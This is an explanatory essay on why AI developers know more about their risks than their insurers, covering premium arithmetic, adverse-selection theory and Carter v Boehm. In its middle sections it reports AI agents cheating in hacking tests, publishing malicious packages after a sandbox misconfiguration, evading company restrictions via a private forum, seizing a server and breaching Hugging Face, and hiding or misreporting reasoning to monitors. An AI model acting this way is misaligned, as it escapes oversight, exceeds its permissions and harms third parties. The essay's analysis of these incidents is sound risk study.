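# Reversed information asymmetry between AI developers and their insurers

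## What does an insurer need to know, and who usually knows it?

An insurer takes on the cost of a customer's uncertain loss for a fixed price, the premium. It has to estimate the likely loss before setting the premium, and the customer may know things about the risk that the insurer does not. Economists call this information asymmetry, which means that one party to a contract knows something relevant that the other does not.

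AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train models, and deployers build those models into their own products. Both now want insurance for the harm their systems may cause. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes a young market in which some insurers exclude AI losses while start-ups, including Trout's own employer, compete to cover them. Insurers have very few past claims to work from, while developers have their own test results and know how their models fail and what they plan for the next version. In ordinary insurance, too, the customer knows a good deal that the insurer does not. People in the field are therefore only partly right when they describe the AI market, as they often do, as a reversal of the normal position in which the insurer is the expert on risk.

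### How a premium is built

A premium covers the expected loss, the insurer's costs, and a margin for uncertainty. Suppose a bakery has a 1 percent chance each year of a fire that does $200,000 of damage. (The figures in this and the other worked examples are invented.) Its expected loss is the probability multiplied by the damage, or $2,000 a year. The insurer might add $600 for selling the policy and handling claims and $200 as a margin, making the premium $2,800. The $800 above the expected loss is called the loading. Customers pay it because they dislike risk. The course notes *Economics of insurance* prove that a risk-averse buyer would want full cover if the loading were zero. With a loading, the buyer does better to keep some of the risk.

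The margin guards against bad luck and against ignorance. Bad luck matters less as an insurer covers more bakeries, provided that the fires are independent of one another. An insurer of 1,000 such bakeries expects ten fires a year, with a standard deviation of about three, so its claims bill will commonly miss the forecast by 30 percent. An insurer of 100,000 bakeries expects 1,000 fires, with a standard deviation of about 31, or 3 percent. Covering more policyholders does not protect an insurer against correlated losses, in which one cause, such as a defect in a shared AI model, affects many policyholders at once.

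Insuring more bakeries does not correct a wrong estimate. If the true chance of fire is 2 percent and the insurer believed 1 percent, every extra bakery adds to the shortfall. An insurer that doubts its own estimate therefore has to charge more or hold more capital in reserve, and Trout points out that scarce capital limits how much risk insurers can take on. Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan describe in *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* how the first insurers of computer attacks faced large losses if they charged too little, but lost business to rivals if they charged too much.

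### Three kinds of knowledge

Underwriting is deciding whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price. An underwriter needs to know the loss distribution for a whole class of customers (how likely losses of each size are over a given period), how risky the particular applicant is, and how that applicant will behave once insured.

A piece of notation from Cohen and Siegelman (2009), in *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, a review of the evidence that the *Journal of Risk and Insurance* published in 2010, helps to keep these apart. They write a policyholder's expected loss as

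expected loss = p(X) × L(Y)

where X stands for everything that affects the chance of a loss and Y for everything that affects its size. For a driver, X includes temperament, speed and miles driven, and Y includes the make of car. The functions p and L turn those facts into a probability and a sum of money.

Insurers know p and L well. Chiappori (1999), in *Asymmetric Information in Automobile Insurance*, notes that insurers often work with databases of several million contracts, far more data than any driver has. Drivers know their own mileage, but Cohen and Siegelman report that drivers tend to overrate how much their skill protects them and underrate how much mileage contributes to accidents. They cite one study in which 80 percent of drivers placed themselves among the safest 20 percent. People who say that the insurer knows more than the customer are referring to knowledge of the loss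 distribution, and they are usually right about that.

The customer usually knows more than the insurer about the contents of X and Y. An application form records age, address and claims history but not temperament, and few insurers check mileage.

Conduct after signing is even harder to know, because the policy itself can change it. Moral hazard occurs when a party takes less care because someone else will pay for the loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, ties its size mainly to the policy's limit, the most the insurer will pay, because a higher limit leaves the customer with less to lose. Insurers respond by making the customer bear a share of each loss, by monitoring, by making cover conditional on safety standards, and by refusing claims from customers who broke the terms. Chiappori limits the problem to precautions that nobody outside the firm can check. If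 an insurer can observe and verify a precaution, the contract can simply require it, as a fire policy may require a minimum of firefighting equipment.

### *Carter v Boehm*

English law took the customer's advantage for granted very early. The leading case concerns Fort Marlborough, a trading post of the East India Company on the coast of Sumatra. On 9 May 1760 Charles Boehm, a London underwriter, insured the fort's governor for £10,000 against its capture by a foreign enemy within a year that had begun the previous October. The French had already taken it in April, though with London six to eight months away by sail neither side there could have heard. Pearson, in *Carter v Boehm*, reconstructs what the governor had known when he wrote home for the insurance. He had a letter reporting that the French had considered an attack and dropped the plan, and he had told the Company's directors that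 the fort could not hold out against them. (Pearson names the governor as Roger Carter; the law report has him as George, and Roger as the brother who arranged the policy.)

Boehm refused to pay, saying Carter had hidden all this. According to the Court of King's Bench report of *Carter v Boehm*, Boehm's lawyers argued that an insurer has a right to know as much as the insured does. The broker admitted that Boehm would probably have declined the business if he had seen the letters. Carter's side answered that every merchant in London knew the fort was weak, and that a customer owes the insurer facts but not his "ideas or speculations" about them. A developer's internal forecast of how its own model might fail would be hard to classify as either fact or speculation.

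In the best-known passage of his 1766 judgment, which Fenchurch Law's *The Good, the Bad & the Ugly* discusses, the Chief Justice, Lord Mansfield, said that the special facts on which a risk depends "lie most commonly in the knowledge of the insured only". The insured must therefore disclose them, an obligation lawyers came to call the duty of utmost good faith. Boehm, the insurer, still lost because the war was public knowledge, he could have asked about the fort, and he had signed the policy, as *Carter v Boehm* puts it, "without asking a question".

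Modern practice still follows Mansfield's division. The insurer is responsible for knowing the general state of the world, and the customer for disclosing what is specific to their own situation. Mansfield also held that the duty to disclose was mutual, so concealment by an underwriter would void the policy too.

### When the buyer knows more

A duty to disclose works only if someone can discover a breach. Economists have asked what happens when the insurer does not learn what the buyer knows.

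Suppose a careful AI developer expects losses of $2 million a year and a careless one expects $10 million. Each knows which it is, but the insurer knows only that there is one of each, so it charges both the average of $6 million (leaving costs and margin aside). The careful developer would pay at most $3 million for cover, so it leaves. The insurer now covers only the careless developer and has to raise the price to $10 million. The careless developer ends up with cover at a fair price, while the careful one goes uninsured even though it would have paid up to $1 million more than its cover costs to supply.

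This is adverse selection, the tendency of worse risks to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them from better ones. George Akerlof's 1970 paper described the same logic in the used-car market, where sellers of good cars withdraw because buyers will pay only the price of an average one. The experimental study *Competitive Insurance Markets and Adverse Selection in the Lab* sets out the insurance version of the model, which predicts that low risks leave the market entirely if insurers sell only one contract with full cover.

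Something similar happened at Harvard University in the 1990s. The university changed its health insurance subsidy so that the most generous plan cost employees about $500 more a year. Cohen and Siegelman report that employees who left it for a cheaper plan were four to five years younger on average than those who stayed, and had lower medical bills. The insurer knew the employees' ages, but its contract barred it from setting prices by age.

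In 1976 Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz proposed solving this problem by offering two contracts and letting customers sort themselves. In the example above, suppose the careless developer would pay up to $12 million for full cover, and each firm values partial cover in proportion. The insurer offers full cover for $10 million or, for $300,000, a policy that pays 15 percent of every loss. The careless developer chooses full cover, which leaves it $2 million better off, because the small policy would be worth $1.8 million to it and leave it only $1.5 million better off. The careful developer takes the small policy, at a fair price, so the insurer can tell the two apart by their choices. But the careful developer still carries 85 percent of its own risk. The insurer cannot offer it much more cover, because if the small policy paid more than a fifth of each loss at the same rate, the careless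 developer would choose it too.

This market is also unstable. Picard (2009) explains that in the Rothschild–Stiglitz model no single contract can keep all customers. If an insurer charges everyone a price that breaks even across the mixture, a rival can offer slightly less cover for noticeably less money, attract only the low-risk customers and leave the first insurer with the rest. For some mixtures of customers, the two-contract arrangement also fails and the model has no equilibrium. In Picard's view, the model explains why real insurers put so much effort into classifying customers, auditing them and adjusting prices to past claims.

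Insuring AI developers is closer to bargaining than to running a pool. The $6 million price made sense only because the insurer knew the mixture of customers, which a car insurer learns from thousands of claims a year. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and five or six possible customers are too few for a useful average. The insurer would negotiate each contract separately, over months, with a customer it knows by name. It can ask for evidence, and the developer can refuse. The developer can also insure itself through a captive, an insurance company that it owns, as Trout says Google and Microsoft already do. Hidden knowledge still does damage in a bargain, since an insurer whose first offer is quickly accepted has reason to wonder what it missed. But the likely result is a low limit, a broad exclusion (a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover) or no deal at all, rather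 than careful customers gradually leaving. The pool model fits deployers reasonably well because there are many thousands of them.

### When the insurer knows more

Most insurance theory assumes that the buyer knows things the insurer doesn't. Abrardi, Colombo and Tedeschi (2025), in *Pretending Ignorance Is Bliss*, count only a few studies that assume the reverse, and the economist Bertrand Villeneuve wrote the main ones.

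Villeneuve (2000), in *The Consequences for a Monopolistic Insurance Firm of Evaluating Risk Better than Customers*, considers a single insurer that judges each customer's risk better than the customer can. Customers who believe their risk is high will pay more, so the insurer has a motive to tell everyone that they are high risks, and a sensible customer will not take its word. The warning is believable only if the insurer sells little cover with it. Holding back cover loses the insurer the most money when the customer is actually a low risk, because a high price earns the most on low-risk customers. Low risks therefore end up better covered than high risks, which is the opposite of Rothschild and Stiglitz's result. Villeneuve adds that the customer's distrust is itself a drawback of the insurer's superior knowledge.

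In a later model by Villeneuve, from 2005, several insurers all see the customer's risk perfectly, and competition can lead to full cover at fair prices. Abrardi and colleagues instead model two insurers who each receive a private, imperfect signal of the risk, as they might from different data or algorithms. In some outcomes, the insurers' offers reveal what they know, and customers get too little cover. In others, both insurers make identical offers, as if neither knew anything, so good and bad risks stay in one pool and both insurers make a profit.

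As their data improve, car and health insurers may be approaching the situation these models describe. For AI, the models are useful mainly as a contrast, because a developer has little reason to fear that an insurer understands the developer's own AI system better and is exploiting that advantage.

### Tests for hidden knowledge

If buyers know more than insurers and act on it, then among customers who look the same to the insurer, those who buy more cover should turn out to have more losses. Economists test for this with two equations:

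cover bought = f(what the insurer can see) + residual 1

losses suffered = g(what the insurer can see) + residual 2

Each residual is what the insurer's own data do not explain. If the two residuals rise and fall together, something the insurer cannot see is affecting both.

In *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (2000), Chiappori and Salanié ran this test on French car insurance. They had nearly all the information that the insurer used to set prices for about 6,000 drivers with one to three years' experience, and compared those who bought only the compulsory liability cover with those who bought more. They also grouped drivers with identical profiles and checked each group separately. With every method, drivers who bought more cover were no more likely to have accidents.

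One explanation is that new drivers have not yet learned how good they are. Alma Cohen's 2005 study of an Israeli insurer supports it. Cohen also found no link among drivers with less than three years' experience. But experienced drivers new to the insurer who chose a low deductible (the part of each loss that the customer bears) made 36 percent more claims than those who chose the standard one. The link held after Cohen allowed for everything the insurer knew about the drivers and their cars. Israeli insurers at the time could not check a driver's record with a rival, and drivers with bad records were the most likely to switch. French insurers do share such information, but *Asymmetric information in insurance* (Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, 2006) later reported a positive link in another French dataset.

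Results vary as much between lines of insurance as within this one. The table draws on the studies that Cohen and Siegelman review.

| Line of insurance | Do people who buy more cover have more losses? |
|---|---|
| Car | No among new drivers in France and Israel; yes among experienced drivers in Israel |
| Annuities (an income for life) | Yes: male buyers in the US and UK die at about two-thirds the rate of men their age, so they cost the insurer more |
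| Life | Generally no: buyers in the US and UK die at lower rates than the population |
| Long-term care | No overall: people do know something about their own risk, but cautious, low-risk people also buy |
| Crop | Mostly yes: riskier farms choose more generous cover |
| Health | Mostly yes: people in poorer health choose more generous plans |

Annuities and life insurance are the most instructive comparison because both depend on how long the customer lives. Annuity sellers usually price on age and sex alone and require no medical examination. Life insurers screen their applicants, and one of the studies in the review concludes that they judge mortality better than the applicants do. An insurer can therefore remove part of the customer's advantage by asking questions. But to turn the answers into a price, a life insurer also needs mortality tables, which it uses to estimate how a given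 blood pressure affects the chance of death within ten years.

A positive result does not show that buyers had hidden knowledge when they bought, because moral hazard, in which having more cover leads people to take more risks, produces the same pattern. Chiappori describes one attempt to separate the two explanations. French insurers gave a discount to young drivers whose parents had good records, and under French pricing rules the discount made an accident less costly for the young driver. If moral hazard dominated, these drivers should have had more accidents than others. They had slightly fewer, which suggests that the discount had picked out better drivers.

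Cohen and Siegelman conclude that nobody should assume adverse selection in a market just because theory allows it. An argument about a particular market should rest on evidence from that market or, failing that, on whether it has the features that have produced adverse selection elsewhere. AI has too few policies and claims to run the test, so an argument about AI can rest only on the comparison of features.

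### What is reversed in AI

An insurer of bakeries or drivers knows p and L from its claims records but can't fully observe X and Y. An insurer of AI developers can't fully observe X and Y either, and it has no claims records from which to estimate p and L. Trout objects that every new risk lacks a loss history, and that this tells us little about how well insurers will eventually price it. Trout worries more that AI changes too fast for insurers to catch up, especially when the customer is a developer. That may be right, but for now the insurer is worse off than an annuity seller, because asking more questions would not be enough. Even if a developer handed over every test result it has, the insurer would still need a way to convert a failure rate in testing into an expected loss in dollars.

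The developer may not know the loss distribution either, because knowing a model well is different from knowing what its failures will cost other people. The reversal is therefore narrower than the phrase "reversed information asymmetry" suggests. With AI, the insurer lacks its usual advantage in knowing the loss distribution and still has its usual disadvantage in judging the applicant's quality and later conduct.

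## What do AI developers know that their insurers do not?

Judging how risky an AI developer is to insure requires knowing how its models fail, what its unpublished tests found, how often it has come close to an accident, and how well its safeguards work. It also requires knowing how heavily customers use its models, what it has built but not released, and what it plans to change. An insurer can learn something about each of these from outside, but much of the public record comes from developers, who decide what to publish and when.

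### Failure modes and test results

Developers usually publish a new model with a system card, which describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Some outsiders also publish test results. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran hacking tests on several models and counted how often each one cheated by doing something out of bounds or expressly forbidden. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model tried to cheat in at least some runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent.

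An underwriter could use these figures to rank the two models but not to set premiums for them. The figures come from hacking exercises, and the same model may behave quite differently when a business uses it to process invoices. The developer has more evidence because it observes the model during training, in its own tests and in its staff's daily use.

Some failures also appear only under particular conditions. Hinton (2026), in *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away*, describes one for cyber insurers, drawing on an assessment that Anthropic published on 9 September 2026. In a partner's evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 received a hacking exercise about a fictional company, with instructions that described the environment as having no internet access. A configuration mistake had left the environment connected to the internet. Claude opened a disposable email account and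 published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen outside computers installed the package, and Anthropic believes that security companies were running all of them as isolated test machines.

A benchmark score would not have warned an insurer about this, because it happened only when a false instruction and a faulty connection combined. Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents with four models, all in one partner's evaluations. An insurer can learn from it what can go wrong, but to estimate how often, the insurer would need to know how many such evaluations ended without incident.

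In other cases, developers publish a conclusion but little else that an insurer can use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". An insurer cannot calculate a premium from "low", because one reader might take it to mean one chance in 100 and another one in 10,000, and the expected loss would differ by a factor of 100.

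### Mythos and the limits of benchmarks

Outsiders mostly compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) sets out a June 2026 analysis by Ed Pocock of how useful those scores are to underwriters. Pocock is global head of cyber security at Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges reinsurance (insurance for insurers).

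Leading models now score so close to the maximum that several benchmarks barely distinguish them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets about 95 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet about 98 percent on HumanEval, a programming test. Developers increasingly train on benchmark material, which raises scores without making a model more reliable. A high-scoring model can still invent facts or misread an instruction, and its user may face a lawsuit as a result. Benchmarks also don't measure whether the same failure would hit many policyholders at once, the correlated loss that insurers fear most. Gallagher Re adds that narrow testing pushes models to behave alike, which makes such losses more likely.

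In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to [more than 40 organisations](#) and withheld it from everyone else because of its skill at hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

Pocock calls restricted release a fourth way to distribute a model, alongside open-source, open-weight (anyone can download the trained model) and proprietary. An insurer can pay to use and test a proprietary model, but it can test a restricted one only if the developer gives it access. Gallagher Re concludes that if restricted release becomes normal and independent evaluators still lack access, insurers will be pricing uncertainty rather than risk, which "almost always leads to higher premiums, narrower coverage or both".

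Suppose an insurer can only narrow a developer's expected loss to between $2 million and $20 million a year. It has to charge a premium towards the top of that range, and a developer with good reason to estimate its expected loss at $4 million will refuse to pay it.

Outsiders had some access to Mythos. The AI Security Institute tested it and published the results within a week of the April announcement. But insurers need wider access to see how a model performs in different real-world uses, according to Gallagher Re, as cited by Reinsurance News. The institute also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already public, did about as well on the same hacking tests. Anthropic had expected rivals to need between six and 18 months to catch up. By June, an insurer worried about what attackers could do with a model like Mythos could therefore study a public one. *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like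 Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (Metz, 2026) reports that Anthropic was by then also widely releasing a version of Mythos that blocks cybersecurity tasks. Insurers could test that version, but it lacked the abilities that had made Anthropic cautious.

Gallagher Re's two complaints also weaken each other, because an insurer gains little from permission to run the usual tests on Mythos if those tests don't predict losses. Restricted release does the most harm when someone has a better test but cannot run it on the model. Gallagher Re names one early candidate for a better test, an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores both how often a model is right and how often it makes things up. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since running the firm's broader Intelligence Index on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000.

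### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused a serious loss but didn't. One example is the abandoned French plan to attack Fort Marlborough, which the governor knew about but his insurer did not. Near misses happen more often than losses, so they are useful to an insurer with few claims to study. Public incident databases are a poor source of them because a near miss leaves no victim to complain or sue.

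Xbow, whose AI agents probe clients' systems for weaknesses with permission, disclosed an incident in July 2026 that had happened seven months earlier. Axios reports that staff had forgotten to switch on the safety guardrails for a laboratory test. The agent broke into a system, stole credentials and used them to map the target's Slack workspace. Unless Xbow had told its insurer privately, an underwriter renewing its policy that spring would not have known about the incident.

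OpenAI also had an incident that it did not mention until outside reporting made it public. Sellers (2026) writes in *Whoops, we did it again* that a group of OpenAI's agents turned a dormant German-language wiki into a private forum for tips on evading the company's restrictions.

Outside testers can report near misses from their own tests. The AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). But the institute sees only its own tests, and developers run many more.

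### The Hugging Face timeline

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's later technical report, except the date of Hugging Face's disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
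| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to find that agents have taken control of an internal server, which OpenAI shuts down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
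| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledges publicly that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know which model had powered the attack. OpenAI acknowledged that its models were involved five days after that disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. For most of that time, any insurer of Hugging Face could not have known who had caused the loss or whom to pursue for compensation. Details came slowly even after that, and on 24 July OpenAI promised a full report but gave no date for it (Fortune, 2026).

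By OpenAI's own dates, the company made the connection only on 20 July and told Hugging Face that day, so the five days were not concealment, though they look like it. The earlier rows matter more to an underwriter. An insurer that signed a policy with OpenAI on 10 July would have been covering a company with two alerts in the previous two weeks, the second about agents that had taken over a server. OpenAI had reported the software flaw to the server's maker, but the public learned about the alerts only after the break-in.

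OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another, although a team elsewhere in the company had seen some of them in May. OpenAI might therefore have answered an insurer's questionnaire honestly but incompletely, depending on who filled it in.

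### Safeguards, usage and planned updates

Anyone with access to a model can try to get past its safeguards, but only the developer can see how often the safeguards work across all its customers. *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, September 2026) reported that the safeguards on Anthropic's updated models would be triggered 85 percent less often by medical or biology questions. Anthropic was responding to complaints that earlier versions refused legitimate requests.

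Whether this makes the models riskier depends on how many of the questions the old safeguards stopped were dangerous. If they stopped 1,000 harmless questions for every dangerous one, Anthropic could remove 85 percent of the interventions without letting anything dangerous through. If the ratio was only five to one, harmless questions made up just 83 percent of the interventions, so removing 85 percent would let some dangerous questions through. An underwriter needs to know that ratio, which can't be calculated from the published percentage.

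Insurers need usage volumes to turn a count of incidents into a failure rate. Suppose the public record shows 40 incidents for one model and ten for another. If customers gave the first model 400 million tasks and the second 20 million, the second is five times as likely to fail on any given task. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to work around the missing figures by building an index of incidents and an index of usage, and their appendix discusses the biases in both. They recommend that insurers form partnerships with the developers of leading models to track how much policyholders use those models.

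Developers could also help an insurer see how concentrated its risks are. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. If an insurer's 1,000 business customers each used one supplier and matched that pattern, at least 267 would depend on the same one. The true number might be 600, but the insurer has no list showing which supplier each customer uses.

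Developers also know what they intend to release next. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 after finding that the model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. On 1 September the company announced that Astra would soon be broadly available, with its strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers. Neither a business building on OpenAI's models nor its insurer could have worked out either decision in advance, though both decisions might affect a year-long policy.

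### Unreleased models

A developer's insurer is exposed to risks from models that the public never sees. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face break-in mainly to an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. An underwriter could not have learned about that prototype from the system cards for OpenAI's public models.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than those they have released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest models can be released safely. Some want to reserve them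 for internal use, and others want the companies to stop training new ones.

The sources are anonymous, and an insurer could not base a price on them. But the companies did not dispute the main point in their replies. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". There is also public evidence of the models' strength, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

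Anthropic's August risk report covers one such model, an internal "Model 2" that appears to be stronger than Mythos and that the company has no plans to release. An insurer can learn from the report that the model exists and roughly where it ranks, but cannot buy access to test it. If developers keep more of their best models in-house, their customers will be less exposed to those models, but the developers' own insurers will still carry the risk of an escape or an accident and will have fewer outside tests to rely on.

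### When the policyholder is a deployer

Most insurers never deal with an AI developer. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports an estimate by Trout and colleagues that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in the conventional cyber, professional and general liability policies that ordinary businesses buy.

An accountancy firm might buy a tax assistant from a software company that built it on a model from OpenAI. The accountants know what they use it for and who checks the results. The software company knows what instructions and filters it added. OpenAI knows how the model fails, what its tests found and when the next version will arrive. The firm's insurer has a contract only with the accountants. Lord Mansfield's duty of disclosure binds them, but they have little to disclose about the model, and OpenAI has no duty to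 answer the insurer's questions because it did not apply for the policy.

Insurers have begun to ask firms that deploy AI more questions. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, describe questionnaires about acceptable-use policies, staff training and human review of AI output. Deployers can answer these questions, and their answers help insurers separate careful firms from careless ones but provide no information about the model. Insurers may also be unable to check the answers. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the controls they claim to have exist.

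Contracts between developers and deployers make the problem worse. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports that these contracts frequently limit the developer's liability, leaving the deployer to bear the loss. An insurer that pays a claim normally takes over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the damage. If the contract caps the developer's liability at $50,000, an insurer that has paid out $3 million can generally recover no more than $50,000. The cap also protects the developer's secrets, because a lawsuit is one of the few ways to force a company to hand over internal records, and few insurers would pay for one to recover so little.

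Without those records, the insurer may struggle even to establish what went wrong. Rosanes describes a likely dispute in which the business blames the system's developer, and the developer replies that the business set the agent up badly or gave it too much access. The developer may hold the logs and test results that could settle the dispute.

### What underwriters know about their customers' AI

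The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the insurance businesses at Lloyd's of London, surveyed its members about AI in 2025. It offered them 65 loss scenarios and asked 31 questions about whichever they chose. It received 144 responses, 94 percent of them from underwriters. Only four scenarios drew enough responses to be included in the published summary, with between six and 19 responses each.

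Many respondents said the questions were hard to answer. The association explains that insurers are "remote to insureds' use of AI", that it is not always clear whether a customer uses AI, and that underwriters collect little data on the subject. There were also few claims to learn from, so most of the answers are opinions.

These opinions were fairly confident. Across all scenarios, 45 percent of responses rated customers' risk management adequate to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in most cases, and another 37 percent rated it adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss. Only 18 percent called it inadequate. In a scenario where professional firms gave clients bad advice because of an AI error, 89 percent thought the firms' risk management was adequate, although 33 percent did not know whether the firms were testing their AI properly. More than half thought such a loss could reach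 the policy's full limit.

Trout and colleagues contrast this confidence with a survey in which only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. They put the share of confident underwriters at nearly half, which matches the 45 percent but leaves out the other 37 percent. The comparison is loose because the Lloyd's survey defined AI broadly enough to include self-driving cars and older machine-learning software, while the one-in-five figure covers only agents.

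## Do developers themselves know how large the risk is?

A developer may know that its model misreads one invoice in 50,000 but not how many of those mistakes will lead to lawsuits or how much courts will award. The insurer has to price these losses, and if the developer cannot predict them either, it has no better estimate to withhold from the insurer.

### Four factors

The expected loss from a year's claims is the product of four numbers:

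expected loss = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents that become paid claims × average payment

Suppose customers use a model 500 million times in a year, and in two of every million uses the model does something that could harm someone. That makes 1,000 incidents. If 1 percent of them become paid claims, the insurer pays ten claims. At an average of $400,000 each, the expected loss is $4 million.

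Because the factors multiply, a fivefold error in any one produces a fivefold error in the result. If 5 percent of incidents lead to a payment instead of 1 percent, the expected loss is $20 million. Measuring its failure rate to within a few percent does little for a developer whose guess about lawsuits is off by a factor of five. Smaller errors also compound. If every factor is twice what the developer assumed, the expected loss is 16 times higher, or $64 million.

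Trout and colleagues use three factors: severity, probability and usage. They define severity as the average cost of an incident, which combines the last two factors above. For liability insurance it helps to keep those two separate, because whether a harmful event leads to a payment depends on the law and the evidence as well as on the model. In the 2025 article on regulation by insurance, Trout makes the related point that a firm can reduce its liability by destroying records of its own negligence, without reducing the harm.

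| Factor | Who knows it best | What limits that knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | The developer, from its own records | Future growth, and what customers do with the output |
| Incidents per use | The developer, from tests and monitoring | Failures that nobody notices or reports |
| Share that become paid claims | Insurers, from claims files | Few claims so far, and unsettled law |
| Average payment | Insurers, from similar claims without AI | Rare, very large losses |

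The developer's advantage is clearest in the first row, because it has usage counts while insurers usually estimate usage from a customer's size or revenue. Trout and colleagues call this method crude, since one firm may occasionally summarise documents with AI while another of the same size runs many AI customer-service agents. The developer also has an advantage in the second row, but it is smaller than it looks.

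### How well developers understand their own models

Developers train a model on data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so they have no design document from which to predict what it will do. Interpretability researchers try to find out how trained models work, but they have not yet fully explained any leading model.

An insurer can manage without a complete explanation of how a model works. Car insurers predict accidents without understanding drivers' brains, and a developer can count a model's failures without explaining them. But the count covers only the conditions in which someone observed the model. Good behaviour on familiar tasks is weak evidence of good behaviour on unfamiliar ones, and some models behave differently when they are being tested.

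Developers have also had to report behaviour they did not expect. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers alarming announcements that AI companies made about their own technology in the months after the attack on Hugging Face. If an insurer had asked OpenAI in early May how likely its test agents were to break into another company by the end of July, OpenAI would probably have given a very low figure in good faith, and the insurer would have been worse off for believing it.

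Past surprises show that a developer's internal estimate can be badly wrong about the kind of event that would cost an insurer most, though a list of them can't establish how often developers are surprised.

### Overconfidence and the winner's curse

Trout argues that developers tend to underestimate the risk, and gives two reasons. If they were equally likely to overestimate it, an insurer could average out their errors across several developers.

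One reason developers may underestimate their own risk is psychological. People who are optimistic in the economists' sense may know the average risk but believe their own is lower. Overconfidence is a form of this optimism in which people overrate their own skill, as most drivers do. Trout cites research finding that founders of technology start-ups are unusually optimistic, overconfident and tolerant of risk. Venture capitalists encourage this by backing companies that pursue very fast growth, expecting a few large successes to pay for many failures. When Trout wrote, no AI company had more than a few years' experience with the technology, and the industry had not had a major accident to learn from.

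The other reason would apply even if developers had no bias on average. When bidders in an auction are unsure what an item is worth, the winner tends to be the one who overestimated its value most. Economists call this the winner's curse. Trout suggests that the developer willing to build the most powerful agents fastest is likewise the one most likely to have underestimated the danger.

Suppose five developers are considering whether to release a similar agent, and the true chance of a disaster is 2 percent. They estimate it at 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 3.5 percent, so their average estimate is correct. If each releases its agent only when its estimate is below 1 percent, only the first developer will do so, and its estimate is a quarter of the true risk. An insurer that covers the release is therefore covering the developer that underestimates the risk the most, even though nobody has lied to the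 insurer.

Developers would soon correct a mistaken estimate of risk if accidents were frequent, as Trout notes, but rare catastrophes give them little chance to learn. A developer's estimate of how often its model invents a citation should therefore be more reliable than its estimate of how often an agent will disable a hospital.

Trout concedes that the lack of accident data "cuts both ways", since insurers have no accidents to learn from either. The argument for trusting insurers more is that they can assign people to study catastrophes, and that those that survive have learned to charge extra for uncertainty. It is plausible that developers tend to underestimate the risk, but nobody has measured this bias. Trout's evidence comes from research on entrepreneurs, managers and auctions, not from comparing AI developers' forecasts with what happened. Developers have also sometimes been cautious.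 Anthropic restricted Mythos and OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of dangers the companies themselves had identified.

If Trout is right, the usual worry about adverse selection may be misplaced, because buyers can exploit private knowledge of their risk only if they have it. Among new drivers in France and Israel, who had yet to learn how safe they were, the riskier ones did not buy more cover. Overconfident developers may even buy too little insurance because they think they will not need it. The insurer's customers would then be safer than the developers that did not buy insurance, a pattern called advantageous selection. Trout finds evidence for this among consumers but leaves open whether firms behave the same way.

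### What insurers learn from claims

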